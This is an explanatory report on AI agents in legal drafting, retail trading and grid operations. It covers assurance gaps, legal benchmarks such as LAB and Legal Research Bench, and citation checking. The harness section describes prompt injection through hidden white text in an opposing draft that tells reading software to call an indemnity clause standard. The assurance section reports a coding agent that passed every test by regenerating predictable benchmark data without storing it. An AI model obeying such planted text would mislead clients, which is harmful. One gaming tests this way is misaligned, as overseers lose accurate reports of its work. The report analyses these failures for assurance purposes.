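# AI agents in legal drafting, portfolio management and critical infrastructure: what assurance is missing

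## How legal, financial and infrastructure work is assured, and where agents now do it

An AI agent is a language model that pursues a task over many steps by calling tools, reading the results and choosing the next step. By late 2026, agents were drafting documents for law firms and placing trades for retail investors, and developers were testing them as assistants to power grid operators. Mistakes in these fields usually harm someone other than the person who made them, such as a client, a saver or a town that loses electricity. Each field therefore developed its own way of deciding which work to rely on, long before language models existed. Lawyers rely on the colleague who signs the work. Financial firms test their models and limit how much anyone can lose, and engineers install equipment whose behaviour they can calculate. Agents don't fit these arrangements well because they have no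 professional licence that could be revoked, their output can differ between two runs on the same input, and their vendors may replace the underlying model at any time.

### What an agent does

A language model on its own can only read and write text. If asked to shorten the payment term in a supply contract, it can write a new clause, but it cannot open the client's files, look up a statute or send the clause to the other side. The software around the model, called the harness, provides its instructions, tools and memory and carries out its actions. At the start of a run, the harness sends the model the task and a description of the tools. The model replies with a request, such as a search of a case-law database. The harness runs the search and adds the results to the model's input, and the model replies with its next request. This repeats until the model reports that it has finished or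 the harness stops it. Because the model can act only through the harness, ordinary code in the harness can block any action the model requests.

Vendors treat the harness as a large part of what they sell. The legal AI company Harvey plans to spend heavily on its harness as well as on training its own models (Ambrogi, 2026, *Harvey Raises Another $550M At A $15.5B Valuation*). *LLM Agents in Law* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of legal agents, explains what the parts of a harness do. Retrieval from statutes and case law lets an answer rest on text that someone can look up, whereas a model alone has only what it learned in training. Planning splits a job such as due diligence (the review of a company's papers before a purchase) into smaller goals. Memory carries facts from one stage of a case to the next, and a second pass, or a second agent, looks for contradictions and missing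 evidence before a human makes the final decision. Financial agents are built similarly. *Agents in the Wild* (Yang, Venkit and colleagues, 2026) describes a common pattern in which one component plans, another executes and another verifies.

These additions remove only particular causes of error. A database search, for example, makes an agent less likely to invent a citation, but it does not stop the agent from citing a real case for a point the case does not support.

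Long runs create further problems. The steps depend on one another, so a wrong date extracted at step 12 can go unnoticed in a calculation at step 300. The model can read only a limited amount of text at once, so the harness has to store notes and summaries, and the agent later treats its own summaries as if they were the source. Circumstances can also change during a run, for example when the other side sends a new draft, a price drops or a storm takes out a transmission line. Yang and colleagues list drift and cascading errors among the failures of deployed agents, alongside hallucination (fluent invention) and deadlock. Some runs have no natural end. The American broker Robinhood (2026) announced a feature called Loops, which turns a strategy into a standing instruction that an agent repeats around the clock, for example by checking the market every morning and trading when certain conditions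 hold.

Reading so much outside material also exposes agents to prompt injection, in which an agent wrongly treats text in a document, message or web page as an instruction. The model receives the client's request and the opposing side's draft as one stream of text, and nothing in that stream reliably marks which sentences it should obey. For example, the draft might contain a line of tiny white type at the foot of a page, telling any software that reads it to report the indemnity clause as standard. A human reviewer would not see the line, but the model would read it along with everything else. A trading agent might encounter such an instruction in a news story, and a grid assistant might encounter one in a maintenance ticket.

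### Assurance, and how it differs from capability

Assurance is confidence that a system will do what is required of it in use, justified in a way that others can inspect. The core of that definition is standard in software engineering. *Reality Is the Final Verifier* (Krentsel, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) applies it to programs written by coding agents, and its explanation of why passing a test falls short of assurance also applies to other work.

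Krentsel and colleagues start from the ordinary development loop, in which a developer or agent revises a program until an evaluator, such as a test suite, accepts it. The evaluator compares the program with written requirements, under assumptions about the environment in which the program will run. The requirements leave out part of what people want (the "requirement gap"), and the assumptions leave out part of the real world (the "model gap"). Even a formal proof that the program meets its requirements under those assumptions narrows neither gap.

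One of their examples shows both at once. An agent was asked to speed up a key-value store, a program that saves data and returns it on request. Its version raised throughput sixfold and passed every correctness test. The benchmark's values were predictable, so the program regenerated them when requested without storing anything. Nobody had specified that the program must store the data it was given, and the test data did not resemble real data.

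The same gaps turn up outside software. An investor asks for a cautious portfolio and does not think to mention that the money has to pay for a house in March. A grid simulation still shows a line in service after a repair crew disconnected it this morning. Krentsel and colleagues argue that in an open, changing world nobody can certify that either gap is closed, because people discover part of what they want only when they see it violated, and because no list of real-world conditions is complete. If so, assurance has to continue after deployment, using evidence from use to revise the requirements and the tests. The argument is conceptual, and it becomes weaker as the task narrows. "Never place an order above $500" leaves much less open to interpretation than "manage my savings", which is one reason bounded deployments are so much easier to defend than general ones.

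An agent has a capability gap if it makes errors, and an assurance gap if nobody can show how often it errs or catch the errors in time. A law firm's agent might get one clause in ten wrong while an associate compares every clause with the client's instructions and logs the corrections. The firm then knows the error rate and can decide whether the arrangement is worth the associate's time. A trading agent might err only once in ten thousand trades, but with nobody able to show that rate and nobody watching when a bad trade happens. The case for relying on the trading agent is weaker, even though it errs far less often.

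Better models narrow the first gap but can widen the second, because when errors are rare, measuring them takes more cases and reviewers get less practice at spotting them.

### How the three sectors did it before

In law, reliability depends on the lawyer who signs or sends the document. That lawyer answers for it to the client in a negligence claim, to the court, which can impose penalties, and to the professional body, which can take away the right to practise. Lawyers also train for years, and senior colleagues customarily read juniors' drafts. Hardly anyone measures error rates. The system works, so far as it does, because the person who signs has read the document, can explain it and has something to lose. If an agent produced the draft in four minutes from nine hundred documents, the lawyer who signs it still faces the same penalties, but the signature is much weaker evidence that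 anyone has read those documents.

Finance relies less on trust in individuals. In model validation, people who did not build a model test it before a firm relies on it and again while it is in use. Separate systems cap the size of orders and positions, supervisors review what traders do, and the firm keeps records so that an examiner can later reconstruct what happened. These controls work best when the behavior of the system being tested stays the same, as it does with the older automated adviser, or robo-adviser. As The News International's *Your AI agent can now trade your money* (2026) describes it, a customer answers a few questions and receives a predefined mix of funds, which the software rebalances from time to time. A validator can check nearly everything such a program will ever do, but cannot do the same for an agent that interprets free-form instructions.

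Infrastructure operators expect both people and control software to be wrong sometimes, so they build the plant to survive errors. A protective relay measures the current on a power line and automatically opens a circuit breaker when the current passes a set value, whatever the control room staff believe. Interlocks block certain combinations of commands. Planners run the grid so that it can lose any single large component without a wider collapse. Control-room operators also train on simulators, follow written procedures and, in many places, hold a certificate. Operators can rely on the protective devices because they are simple enough that engineers can test them exhaustively and estimate how often they fail. Nobody can do that with a language model, so for this sector it is usually more useful to examine the safeguards between the model and the equipment.

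The consequences of an error differ as much as the checks do.

| | Law | Finance | Infrastructure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reversing an error | Easy until someone signs, files or sends the document; afterwards it may take the other side's consent or a court's permission | An opposite trade closes the position, at whatever the price now is | Operators can reverse many commands; they cannot reverse an injury or a burnt-out transformer |
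| Speed of harm | Days to years | Seconds to days; poor investment choices take years | Fractions of a second for electrical faults, hours for some water and gas failures |
| Who is hurt | Mainly the client, sometimes the other party | The investor, and other investors if many agents sell together | The public, most of whom never chose the system |
| Checking the answer | Quotations and cross-references, yes; the wisdom of a clause, often only in a later dispute | Whether a trade matched the order, yes; whether it was a good trade, only over a long record | Largely by calculation, provided the data on the system's state are current |

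The last row matters most, because assurance for an agent depends on having something to compare its work with. Infrastructure, where errors can kill, is in one respect the best placed of the three, because an engineer can compute whether a proposed switching plan would overload a line before anybody touches a switch. Investors have no comparable check, and they cannot tell from results alone whether a portfolio that gained 20% was well chosen or reckless and lucky. A lawyer may wait years to learn that a termination clause does not do what the client wanted. Infrastructure's disadvantage is time, because once a fault has begun, electrical equipment has to respond before a human could finish reading the alarm.

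### How far deployment had gone by late 2026

Adoption figures combine three arrangements that carry very different risks. An agent may give advice, leaving a person to decide and act. It may draft for approval, preparing the whole document or order, which a person then releases. Or it may act without approval, in which case the harness carries out the agent's choice without anyone checking it first.

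Infrastructure has adopted agents least. Grid assistants are mostly prototypes or advisory tools. They search procedures, summarise reports on equipment outages or set up simulations for engineers, and the operator issues any command through the existing control system. Power companies have for decades let automatic controls adjust the output of generating plants every few seconds without approval, but unlike agents, these controls follow fixed equations that engineers can test.

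In legal work, agents mostly produce drafts for approval. According to Ambrogi, Harvey's cofounder Winston Weinberg said in September 2026 that the company had more than 3,000 customers, including 80% of the top 100 law firms, and annual recurring revenue above $400 million. These are the company's own figures, and the customer count does not show how many lawyers at each firm use the product. Adoption was much lower in a Thomson Reuters survey from earlier in the year, in which 15% of more than 1,500 organisations already used agentic AI and nearly a third had no plans to, as Furman reported in *Law Firms and Legal Departments Dip Toes Into Agentic AI*. The sample included tax firms and government bodies as well as law firms and corporate legal departments, so the survey does not contradict Harvey's claim about the largest law firms, but it suggests that they are a poor guide to adoption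 elsewhere.

Plain generative AI had spread further. In Thomson Reuters' *2026 AI in Professional Services Report* (2026), 40% of respondents said their organisations used it, up from 22% a year before. Only 18% said their organisations measured their return on investment from AI. That measure would not show whether the tools were reliable, but an organisation that does not track it probably does not know its tools' error rates either. The report also found that 40% of professionals had received conflicting instructions, with some clients telling them to use AI and others telling them not to.

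Retail investing has gone furthest in letting agents act without approval. In May 2026 Robinhood let customers connect outside agents to its platform through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for linking models to tools. The cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase followed in June with Coinbase for Agents, which lets assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude trade and make payments from a user's account within limits the user sets, and the German broker Scalable Capital has since opened its platform to AI assistants too, The News International reported. The brokers eToro and Public also accept outside agents, according to *Robinhood just rolled out trading agents to millions* (Roberts, 2026).

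By 29 September more than 150,000 Robinhood customers, about 0.5% of its roughly 29 million, had opened agentic accounts, all through the technical route. That day the company announced Robinhood Agents, an in-app version that customers set up just by naming the agent, opening a separate account and picking a model. Roberts wrote that every customer would have access that week, but Robinhood's announcement promised it "soon" to eligible customers in the United States. It was live by the company's earnings call on 27 October, when chief executive Vlad Tenev described agents trading directly in the app. He said the in-app tools were at an early stage and that customers held more than $250 million in agentic accounts, according to the Chinese transcript in 金融界's *Robinhood(HOOD.US)Q3电话会* (2026).

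The October figure comes to about $1,700 for each of September's 150,000 accounts, and is well under 0.1% of the nearly $400 billion on Robinhood's platform. Most of these customers seem to be experimenting with money they can afford to lose. Tenev said use and trading were accelerating, so the October figure may soon be out of date.

Roberts reported that agents were "transacting" on Robinhood nearly 30 million times a day. Robinhood says that agents use its tools almost 30 million times a day, which includes looking up a price or reading a balance. That is around 200 tool uses per account per day, which is implausible as a count of trades, though software that keeps checking the market could plausibly use tools that often. No figure has been published for the number of trades or the share made without a human's approval.

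That share matters because one product can do anything from giving advice to acting unsupervised, and the customer chooses how much it does. Robinhood's in-app agents can research and suggest. The customer approves each trade by default but can switch approval off at any time. The agent can reach only the funds in its separate account. This is a hard limit, meaning that ordinary software enforces it whatever the model outputs. In a simple account, it caps the loss at what the customer moved in, but the customer can still lose all of that, and the limit provides no evidence about how likely that is. The choice of model makes that likelihood harder to judge. The demonstration that Roberts saw offered two OpenAI models and one from Anthropic, and a good record with one of them would be weak evidence about the others.

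According to The News International's summary, FINRA, which oversees American brokers, warned in its 2026 oversight report that general-purpose agents may lack the financial knowledge for complex tasks. It also warned that agents may act beyond what their users intended, and that their many-step reasoning is hard to audit afterwards. A more knowledgeable model would address the first warning, which concerns capability, but would not solve the assurance problem of auditing its reasoning.

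Professional traders, who have used automated execution for decades, are more reluctant. In *Agentic traders ‘a long way off,’ say their human counterparts*, St. Clair (2026) reported in late November that traders expect the risk of rogue agents and the value of human relationships to keep them in work for a while. They have an obvious interest in that forecast, but a risk manager with no job at stake could also cite the danger of rogue agents. Professionals work in firms with risk managers, independent validators and order limits, while a retail customer who switches off trade approval is constrained only by the account balance and whatever limits the app provides.

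## How small errors add up in long legal work

A lawyer who has to approve an agent's draft needs some idea of how far to trust it. In 2026 results from the most demanding test of legal drafting, the best agents get about 96% of details right, but roughly three quarters of their documents get at least one detail wrong. One mistake is enough to spoil a document, and a long legal document gives an agent dozens of chances to make one.

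### Why a memo gets no credit for being nearly complete

Most of these figures come from the Legal Agent Benchmark (LAB), which Harvey released in May 2026. *Open-Sourcing Harvey's Long Horizon Legal Agent Benchmark* (Grupen, Pereyra and Pereyra, 2026) describes more than 1,200 tasks in 24 practice areas, graded against over 75,000 expert-written criteria, or about 60 per task. Each task imitates an assignment from a partner to an associate. The agent receives an instruction of about 50 words and a folder of client documents, some of them irrelevant, and must produce a finished piece of work.

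One task concerns the fictional purchase of a software company for $458 million. The agent has to find the change-of-control clauses in the company's contracts, which give the other party certain rights if the company is sold, and write a memo for the deal team and the board. The folder holds eight important contracts among other papers, with nine legal issues hidden in them. The memo has to meet 57 criteria. For example, it must point out that a particular licence stops being exclusive after a sale, add up the financial exposure, and reconcile contracts that define a change of control differently.

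There are two ways to turn such grades into a score. The criterion pass rate is the share of criteria that the work meets. The all-pass rate is the share of tasks on which the work meets every criterion, so a memo that meets 56 of its 57 criteria counts as a failure, the same as one that meets none.

Grupen and colleagues argue that a report that finds eight of ten risks is "not 80% useful", because either of the missing two could change the price or come to light after the deal closes. Omissions are also hard to catch in review. If a memo leaves out a contract, the partner reading it cannot see the gap. She has to go back through the contracts, which is much of the work she had hoped to save.

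The argument holds only if the client needs every criterion to be met. LAB's criteria cover facts, conclusions and deadlines, but also some formatting choices, and few clients would consider a memo incomplete because of a misplaced heading.

### What the leaderboards show

*Initial Results on Legal Agent Benchmark* (Grupen, Pereyra and Pereyra, 2026) reports Harvey's first results, from 26 May 2026. The best model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7, fully passed only 7.1% of tasks, at about $51 and 22 minutes per task. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 passed 2.1%.

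By 19 November, Google's Gemini 4 Argon had the top score on *HLAB-Vals-1.1* (2026), a leaderboard from the AI evaluation company Vals AI. It met 96.3% of the criteria, but met every criterion on only 27.1% of tasks, which is the score the leaderboard reports. Four other models met at least 95.5% of the criteria, and met every criterion on 21% to 25% of tasks. The test has only 120 tasks, so the standard error on the top score is about four percentage points, and the order of the top few models means little.

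The *Harvey LAB-AA v1.1 Benchmark* is a newer leaderboard from Artificial Analysis, an independent testing firm. This version adds a check for invented material. A task scores zero if the document contains a false statement that would mislead a reader on a point of substance, even if the document meets every criterion. In early December OpenAI's Astra for Law 6.2 led with 20.8%, followed by GPT-6.2 Astra with 15.0%. Meta's Muse Spark 1.3 met more of the criteria than Astra for Law (96.0% against 94.4%), but it averaged 1.68 such false statements per task, compared with 0.03 for Astra for Law, and scored only 8.9%.

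A list of criteria specifies what a document should contain, but no one can list every false statement it should leave out. Krentsel and colleagues describe this requirement gap in software. A firm that looked only at the criterion pass rate would have picked the model that produces more fabricated material.

The 7.1% and 27.1% scores come from different set-ups, so the rise between them can't be read as a fourfold improvement. Vals AI runs Harvey's harness with its own repairs, and warns that its results are not comparable with its earlier leaderboard or with Artificial Analysis's. Artificial Analysis built its own harness and left out Harvey's document-making tools, according to *Announcing Harvey LAB-AA* (2026). It has since changed its judges (the models that grade the work) and its scoring rule.

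| Leaderboard | Date in 2026 | Best all-pass rate | Judges | Main difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grupen and colleagues (Harvey) | 26 May | 7.1%, Claude Opus 4.7 | Several model families, averaged | Harvey's own set-up |
| Artificial Analysis, first version | 7 July | 14.2%, Claude Fable 5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro alone | Own harness, simpler tools |
| Vals AI, v1.1 | 19 November | 27.1%, Gemini 4 Argon | GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Harvey's harness with repairs |
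| Artificial Analysis, v1.1 | Early December | 20.8%, Astra for Law 6.2 | GPT-6 Sol, Grok 4.7 and Claude Opus 5.5 | A serious invention cancels the task |

Even the ranking of models depends on the set-up. GPT-6.2 Astra is second at Artificial Analysis and twelfth at Vals AI. Claude Opus 5 is first on another leaderboard, Mercor's *Harvey LAB*, with 17.8%. A law firm that wants to know how an agent will perform in its own software therefore has to test it there.

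Harvey also sells legal AI. Ambrogi pointed out on LawNext that Harvey's team chose the tasks and decided what good legal work looks like, though he did not think this made the benchmark unreliable. Harvey now also competes on LAB with a model it trained from Kimi K3. Harvey says this model places second on the benchmark and completes almost twice as many of the held-out tasks as Kimi K3. Vals AI and Artificial Analysis are separate companies, but they use Harvey's tasks and criteria, so their results are not an independent check on those choices.

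### The arithmetic of sixty criteria

Suppose an agent has a 96.3% chance of meeting each criterion, and that success on one has no bearing on success on the next. Its chance of meeting all 60 is 0.963 multiplied by itself sixty times:

0.963⁶⁰ ≈ 0.10

If errors were independent, an agent that met 96.3% of the criteria would produce a fully correct document about one time in ten. Gemini 4 Argon did so 27% of the time. The most likely explanation is that its errors cluster, with several in some tasks and none in others. It missed about 2.2 criteria per task on average, so if 27% of tasks had no misses, the rest averaged about three each.

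Part of the difference may arise because tasks vary in length. If half the tasks had 30 criteria and half had 90, the average would still be 60, but independent errors would give an all-pass rate of about 18%, because the short tasks are much easier to complete. Without the results for each task, outsiders cannot separate this effect from real clustering of errors.

Errors cluster much more clearly in a larger experiment. In *Parthenon Law*, Geng and Liu (2026) ran ten combinations of model and harness on LAB's full public set of 1,251 tasks (12,510 runs). Claude Sonnet 4.6, in the Claude Code harness, met 82.8% of the criteria and fully passed 11.8% of the tasks. With independent errors, an 82.8% criterion pass rate would produce that task pass rate only if each task had about 11 criteria, but the median task had 57. GPT-5.5, in a different harness, met 79.8% of the criteria, only three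 points fewer, but fully passed 3.8% of the tasks. So the criterion pass rate is a poor guide to how many documents will be complete.

Clustering of errors would help a law firm that could predict which tasks would go wrong, because it could give those to lawyers and review the rest more lightly. Practice area helps a little with that prediction. On Vals AI's leaderboard, the models together fully passed 30.5% of energy and natural resources tasks, the highest figure for any area. More than two thirds of the results even in that area had something wrong, so practice area is far from enough to decide which drafts a lawyer can skip.

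Suppose a firm wanted 99 documents in 100 to be complete. With 60 independent criteria per document, the agent could make only about one error per 6,000 criteria. Gemini 4 Argon makes about one in 27, over two hundred times as many. If errors continued to occur in groups of three, the limit would be one in 2,000, still less than one-seventieth of the current rate. Confirming such a low rate would also require a large number of graded tasks.

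The calculation assumes that an agent writes a document once. In practice, contracts go through many rounds of editing, and each round can damage text that was already right. *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate* (2026) tested 19 models on long editing jobs in 52 professional fields. The best models of the time, including Claude 4.6 Opus and GPT 5.4, had corrupted an average of 25% of a document's content after 20 interactions. The damage came in rare, severe errors rather than a steady loss of about 1.4% per interaction, so a reviewer who checked only a few edits could easily have found nothing wrong.

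The models tested are now several generations old. The test also covers fields such as crystallography and music notation, whose files look little like contracts, so the 25% figure is not a reliable estimate for legal work. The same mechanism should still apply there, because an agent that rewrites a file can change a clause nobody asked it to touch.

### Which parts agents get wrong

Geng and Liu sorted the failed criteria by the reasons the judge gave. Nearly two thirds fell into five groups: missing facts, wrong or missing numbers and dates, misapplied legal rules, faults in the document's form, and gaps in coverage. The mix was similar in all 24 practice areas. Often the information was in the client's folder but was left out of the finished document. Faults of form accounted for only about 8% of GPT-5.5's failures, so strictness about formatting cannot explain most of its low score.

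LAB gives the agent a closed folder, whereas in legal research the agent has to find the relevant law itself. *Legal Research Bench* (Drozdov, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 models on 413 questions about American law. Practising attorneys wrote each question, along with a reference answer and an average of 9.4 criteria. They kept only criteria that they considered necessary for a correct answer and, taken together, sufficient for one, which makes all-pass grading easier to defend here than on LAB. An answer also fails if a link it cites is dead or leads to something other than the authority it names.

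Claude Opus 4.8 did best, earning 85.4% of the available points with partial credit, but only 42.9% of its answers were fully correct. Across all the models, 29.5% of answers missed at least one of the criteria that the attorneys had weighted most heavily, such as the central legal conclusion. Another 4.3% met every criterion and failed only because of a bad source. Omissions were far more common than bad sources on this benchmark, although fabricated citations have already embarrassed lawyers in court.

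In a sample question, a haulage company leases two refrigerated trailers, the trailers break down, and the manufacturer goes bankrupt. The company wants to know whether it can stop paying the finance firm that owns them. It cannot, because under Virginia law it must pay whether or not the trailers work. Opus 4.8 cited eight genuine authorities but missed one of the 12 criteria. Kimi K2.6 made 174 tool calls and met all 12, but cited no authority. Grok 4.3 never opened the case-law database and earned 76% of the points. A lawyer would need to check whether Opus's answer was complete, find sources for Kimi's, and check whether Grok had looked in the right place.

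Agents had the most trouble with questions that required them to reconcile several sources, such as courts that disagree or statutes that overlap. The all-pass rate was 20.4% on these questions, compared with 29.9% on others. Every model did worse on them, and the difference remained after the researchers adjusted for the number of criteria and sources. Questions about whether an old rule was still good law were no harder than average. The models seem to find individual rules fairly well but struggle to combine them. This matters because clients tend to pay lawyers for help with questions that have no ready answer.

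Answers were less likely to meet every criterion when a question had more of them, as expected when each criterion is another chance to fail. The all-pass rate was 41.8% on questions with six or fewer criteria and 15.2% on those with thirteen or more. Questions with more criteria may also be harder in other ways, so the number of criteria may not explain the whole drop.

The models also tended to fail on the same questions. Drozdov and colleagues put the correlation between models' results on the same question at 0.40, where zero would mean that one model's failure did not help predict another's. A firm that uses a second model to check the first should therefore expect less protection than if their errors were independent, because the second model is more likely than usual to fail on a question the first got wrong.

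Progress on this benchmark has been quick. On 5 November, Gemini 4 Carbon led the live leaderboard, Vals AI's *Legal Research Bench* (2026), with 55.8%. Opus 4.8 scored 43.8%, close to its result in the original study, so the newer model's lead probably reflects a better model more than an easier test. Gemini 4 Carbon still made at least one error on nearly half the questions.

### Whether more effort or more checking helps

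Drozdov and colleagues found no sign that models which worked longer or cost more did better. Opus 4.8 scored highest with an average of 11.7 turns per question, the fewest of any model. Kimi K2.6 took almost 100 turns and got 15.5% of questions fully right. GPT-5.5 cost $7.34 per question, compared with $2.97 for Opus 4.8, and scored slightly lower. How agents used their turns seemed to matter more. Stronger ones read and verified authorities, while weaker ones often repeated searches. Without tools, Opus 4.8's score fell from 42.9% to 8.7%.

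The results on LAB are more mixed. Artificial Analysis reported in July that higher scores generally went with more work per task. Yet Claude Sonnet 5 took about 161 turns per task, the most of any model, and passed 5.0%, while Claude Fable 5 took about 64 and passed 14.2%. These comparisons are between different models, and a weak model may take many turns without making progress, so they do not show whether a strong model would benefit from more turns. Geng and Liu came closer to testing this by varying the reasoning budget within a fixed set-up, and found that a larger budget did not steadily raise the score.

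Checking looks more promising. Grupen and colleagues examined the traces of Harvey's first runs, which record what each agent did and in what order. Agents that checked a draft and then revised it had all-pass rates 1.5 percentage points higher on average, while those that drafted without later review scored 1.2 points lower. These differences are large given that the best model passes only 7.1% of tasks.

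They are also correlations, since nobody told some agents to revise and others not to. Opus 4.7 revised its own work most visibly and also had the highest score, but it may have scored well for reasons unrelated to revising. An agent that has understood a matter may also more easily spot what its draft lacks, in which case revision is partly a sign that the work was already going well.

Geng and Liu came closer to an experiment by keeping the model and its harness fixed and adding their own framework, Parthenon. It supplies work plans for different kinds of task, reference material on legal deadlines and authorities, and mandatory checks run by ordinary software. These checks, for example, compare dates and figures with the sources and look for missing sections. With Parthenon, GPT-5.5 met 89.9% of the criteria, up from 79.8%, and fully passed 137 tasks, up from 47.

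This is better evidence that structured checking helps, with two reservations. The framework added plans, reference material and checks together, so the gain cannot be credited to the checks alone. The framework also contains 1,251 work plans, the same as the number of tasks in the benchmark. Geng and Liu screened the plans for answers and withheld the grading criteria from the system that wrote the plans, but they measured the gain on those same public tasks. A firm with different work might see a smaller gain.

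Parthenon raised Sonnet 4.6's criterion pass rate from 82.8% to 90.2%, about the same gain as a better model would bring, but the all-pass rate hardly moved, from 11.8% to 12.0%. The framework repaired many errors, but almost always in documents that still had others. This saves work for a lawyer who corrects every draft anyway, but barely helps a firm that hopes to send some drafts out unread.

### Is all-pass grading too strict?

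Daily users might object that a 27% score makes these tools sound useless, which they plainly are not. Part of the objection concerns the grading, since lawyers do not always agree on whether an answer meets a criterion. When Drozdov and colleagues had three attorneys grade the same 341 items, pairs of attorneys agreed on 83.4% of them. If experts differ on one item in six, whether some answers failed is a matter of opinion.

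The model that grades the work also makes mistakes, and they compound as the agent's do. In the same study, the chosen judge, GPT-5.4, wrongly failed about one in ten of the items that most attorneys passed. If those mistakes were independent, a perfect answer with nine criteria would have only a 38% chance of passing. But the judge's verdict on the whole answer matched the attorneys' majority 86.7% of the time, nearly as often as the attorneys matched one another, so its mistakes must cluster too.

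LAB's lists are about six times as long, so a judge's mistakes matter more. If judges wrongly failed 1% of criteria at random, a flawless document with 60 criteria would pass only 55% of the time. Judges failed only 3.7% of Gemini 4 Argon's criteria in total, so they wrongly failed at most that many. But even an error rate too small to notice in the criterion pass rate could cause them to fail a substantial share of its documents that met every criterion.

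Using several AI models as judges, as Vals AI and Artificial Analysis do, reduces the influence of any one model's quirks, but the judges can still agree on a wrong answer if they share a misunderstanding of the law. *SoK* (2026), a survey of automatic graders for legal answers, found that several benchmarks report how often their judges agree with each other but not how often they agree with people.

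Faults in the test probably also made the earlier scores too low. For the version that Vals AI now runs, Harvey removed 17 criteria that no agent could have met and replaced a source document that did not match its task. If these 120 tasks have 60 criteria each, those 17 are only about 0.2% of the total. But each one made its task impossible to pass, so if they were in 17 different tasks, no agent could have passed 14% of the benchmark. Vals AI also found that judges could not see tracked changes in Word files, so they could not properly grade an agent's edits to a contract. After the repairs, the best agent still failed almost three tasks in four, so faults of this kind explain only part of the shortfall.

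A deeper objection is that checklists miss much of what makes legal work good. In *JudgmentBench*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026) had a model write answers to 30 legal tasks at three levels of quality, and asked 51 lawyers to assess them. When the lawyers chose the better of two answers, their combined rankings had an average correlation of 0.908 with the intended order. When they scored each answer against a list of criteria, the correlation was 0.150, barely better than random, and the work took more than twice as long as comparing answers.

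The gap is striking, but about two thirds of the lawyers' above-chance preference for the better answers was associated with length. Those answers were usually longer, and lawyers may simply have favoured long ones. The experiment also varied qualities such as depth and nuance, which a list of required facts was unlikely to capture. The result is a good reason not to use criteria to decide which of two complete memos is better. Criteria may still help to check whether a memo has left out a contract, since a lawyer who compares two memos may not notice that both have left out the same one.

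The leaderboards rank models only against each other. Their biggest gap is the lack of a human score, because an associate writing the same 57-criterion memo would probably miss something too. Models did very well when researchers compared them with human experts on short legal answers. In *Law Professors Prefer AI Over Peer Answers* (Salinas, Frieders and colleagues, 2026), sixteen contract law professors answered questions of the kind students bring to office hours, then chose blind between their colleagues' answers and those of two AI systems. They preferred the AI answer about 75% of the time. They flagged 3.5% of AI answers as harmful to a student's learning, against 12.1% of their colleagues'. The AI systems dated from 2025, and newer ones are better.

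Those were short answers, with little that could be left out, so the result does not carry over to a memo drawn from eight contracts. But it is a reason not to assume that a human draft would score near 100%. A low all-pass rate means that a firm should not send out the agent's work unread, but firms don't usually send out a junior's work unread either. Whether the agent saves time or money depends on how long a lawyer takes to find perhaps three faults among sixty points. The leaderboards report the agent's minutes and dollars per task, but not the lawyer's.

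## Checking legal documents before they leave the firm

A lawyer reviewing an agent's draft can start with the citations, because each one points to a text the lawyer can look up. Most of the AI errors that courts have put on public record are also in citations. But many documents that leave a firm, especially contracts, contain few or no citations, and no judge reads them unless something goes wrong.

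### One citation, four checks

In January 2026 a law firm filed a brief in Delaware's Court of Chancery, which hears the state's corporate disputes, after revising it with an AI tool. The brief cited a 2002 decision, *Perconti v. Thornton Oil Corp.*, for the idea that fiduciaries (people, such as company directors, who must act for someone else's benefit) nearly always share the financial interests of the organisation they serve. The decision contains no such idea. Vice Chancellor Lori Will (2026) pointed out in *Kevin Leiske et al. v. Robert Gregory Kidd et al* that it concerns the use of corporate money for personal benefit.

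The first check is whether the cited authority exists. Software can mostly settle this by looking up the citation and comparing the case name. *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records* (Hicks, 2026) describes a tool from the nonprofit Free Law Project that checks every citation in a brief against a database of more than 18 million citations. *Perconti* is a real case, so it passes. A citation that the software cannot find may still be genuine, because databases have gaps. When *Citation Grounding Measures the Oracle* (2026) checked the same AI answers against different databases, the measured rate of fake citations changed.

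Next, software that has the full opinion can search it for the exact words of each quotation. The Delaware brief had put false statements of law in quotation marks. When the other side objected, the plaintiffs' lawyers filed a corrected version that removed the quotation marks but kept the statements. The brief was still as wrong about the law, but a quotation checker would have had nothing to compare.

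*Perconti* fails the third check, whether the case supports the point. Someone has to read the decision and compare it with the argument, and lawyers can reasonably disagree about how far a ruling on one set of facts extends to another. *Commit or Abstain?* (Demir, 2026) reports that a real authority was cited for something it did not support in 933 of 2,203 court matters involving AI errors.

Finally, the case must still be good law. Lawyers check this with a citator, a service that records how later decisions have treated earlier ones. A citator can flag a reversal automatically, but a court may overturn a decision on one point and leave the rest in force, so a lawyer has to decide whether the part the document relies on is still valid.

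AI can help with all four checks, but it is not yet reliable enough to replace the reader. Liu, Stammbach and Henderson (2026), in *Who Checks the Citations?*, planted errors in excerpts from appellate briefs that lawyers had filed before ChatGPT existed. An agent built on GPT-5, with access to legal search tools, caught 84.4% of the errors in their full test set. Its F1 score, which also penalises false alarms, was only 55.0%, implying that more than half of its warnings were wrong. It caught 95.2% of altered quotations and 83.2% of misrepresented holdings (what a court decided), but only 52.8% of wrong page references, partly because free sources often lack page numbers. GPT-5 is more than a year old, and newer models would probably do better.

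A checker also has to answer "none of these" when no option is right. Demir gave models a passage from a court opinion with the description of a cited case removed, and asked them to pick the right description from a list. In the 1,670 items where the right description was missing, six ordinary language models still picked a wrong one 38% to 86% of the time. The most cautious of four "decision models", which return probabilities instead of text, did so 30% of the time, but it also rejected 26% of the items that had a right answer. These were mostly cheap models on low reasoning settings, and they never saw the cited case itself, so the test is better evidence of how readily they guess than of how well an agent would check a case it could open.

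A firm that verifies its citations and then lets an agent polish the prose has to verify them again, because the agent can introduce invented cases. ABA Journal's *Buchalter escapes sanctions after associate who used AI for 'wordsmithing' takes blame* reported that a lawyer at the firm Buchalter had used AI for "wordsmithing" in a 2025 Oregon case, and that invented cases ended up in the filing.

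### How often the tools get the law wrong

Varun Magesh and colleagues preregistered the best-known test of commercial legal research tools, meaning that they fixed their method in advance. The tools searched legal databases before answering, and their makers had marketed some of them as free of hallucinations. They still hallucinated on 17% to 33% of queries, according to UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026), which dates the article on the test to 2025. These figures describe earlier versions of the products and are now mainly of historical interest, but the caution still applies. Demir reports that in October 2026 a federal court reviewed filings whose author admitted taking legal propositions from a Westlaw AI tool without confirming them.

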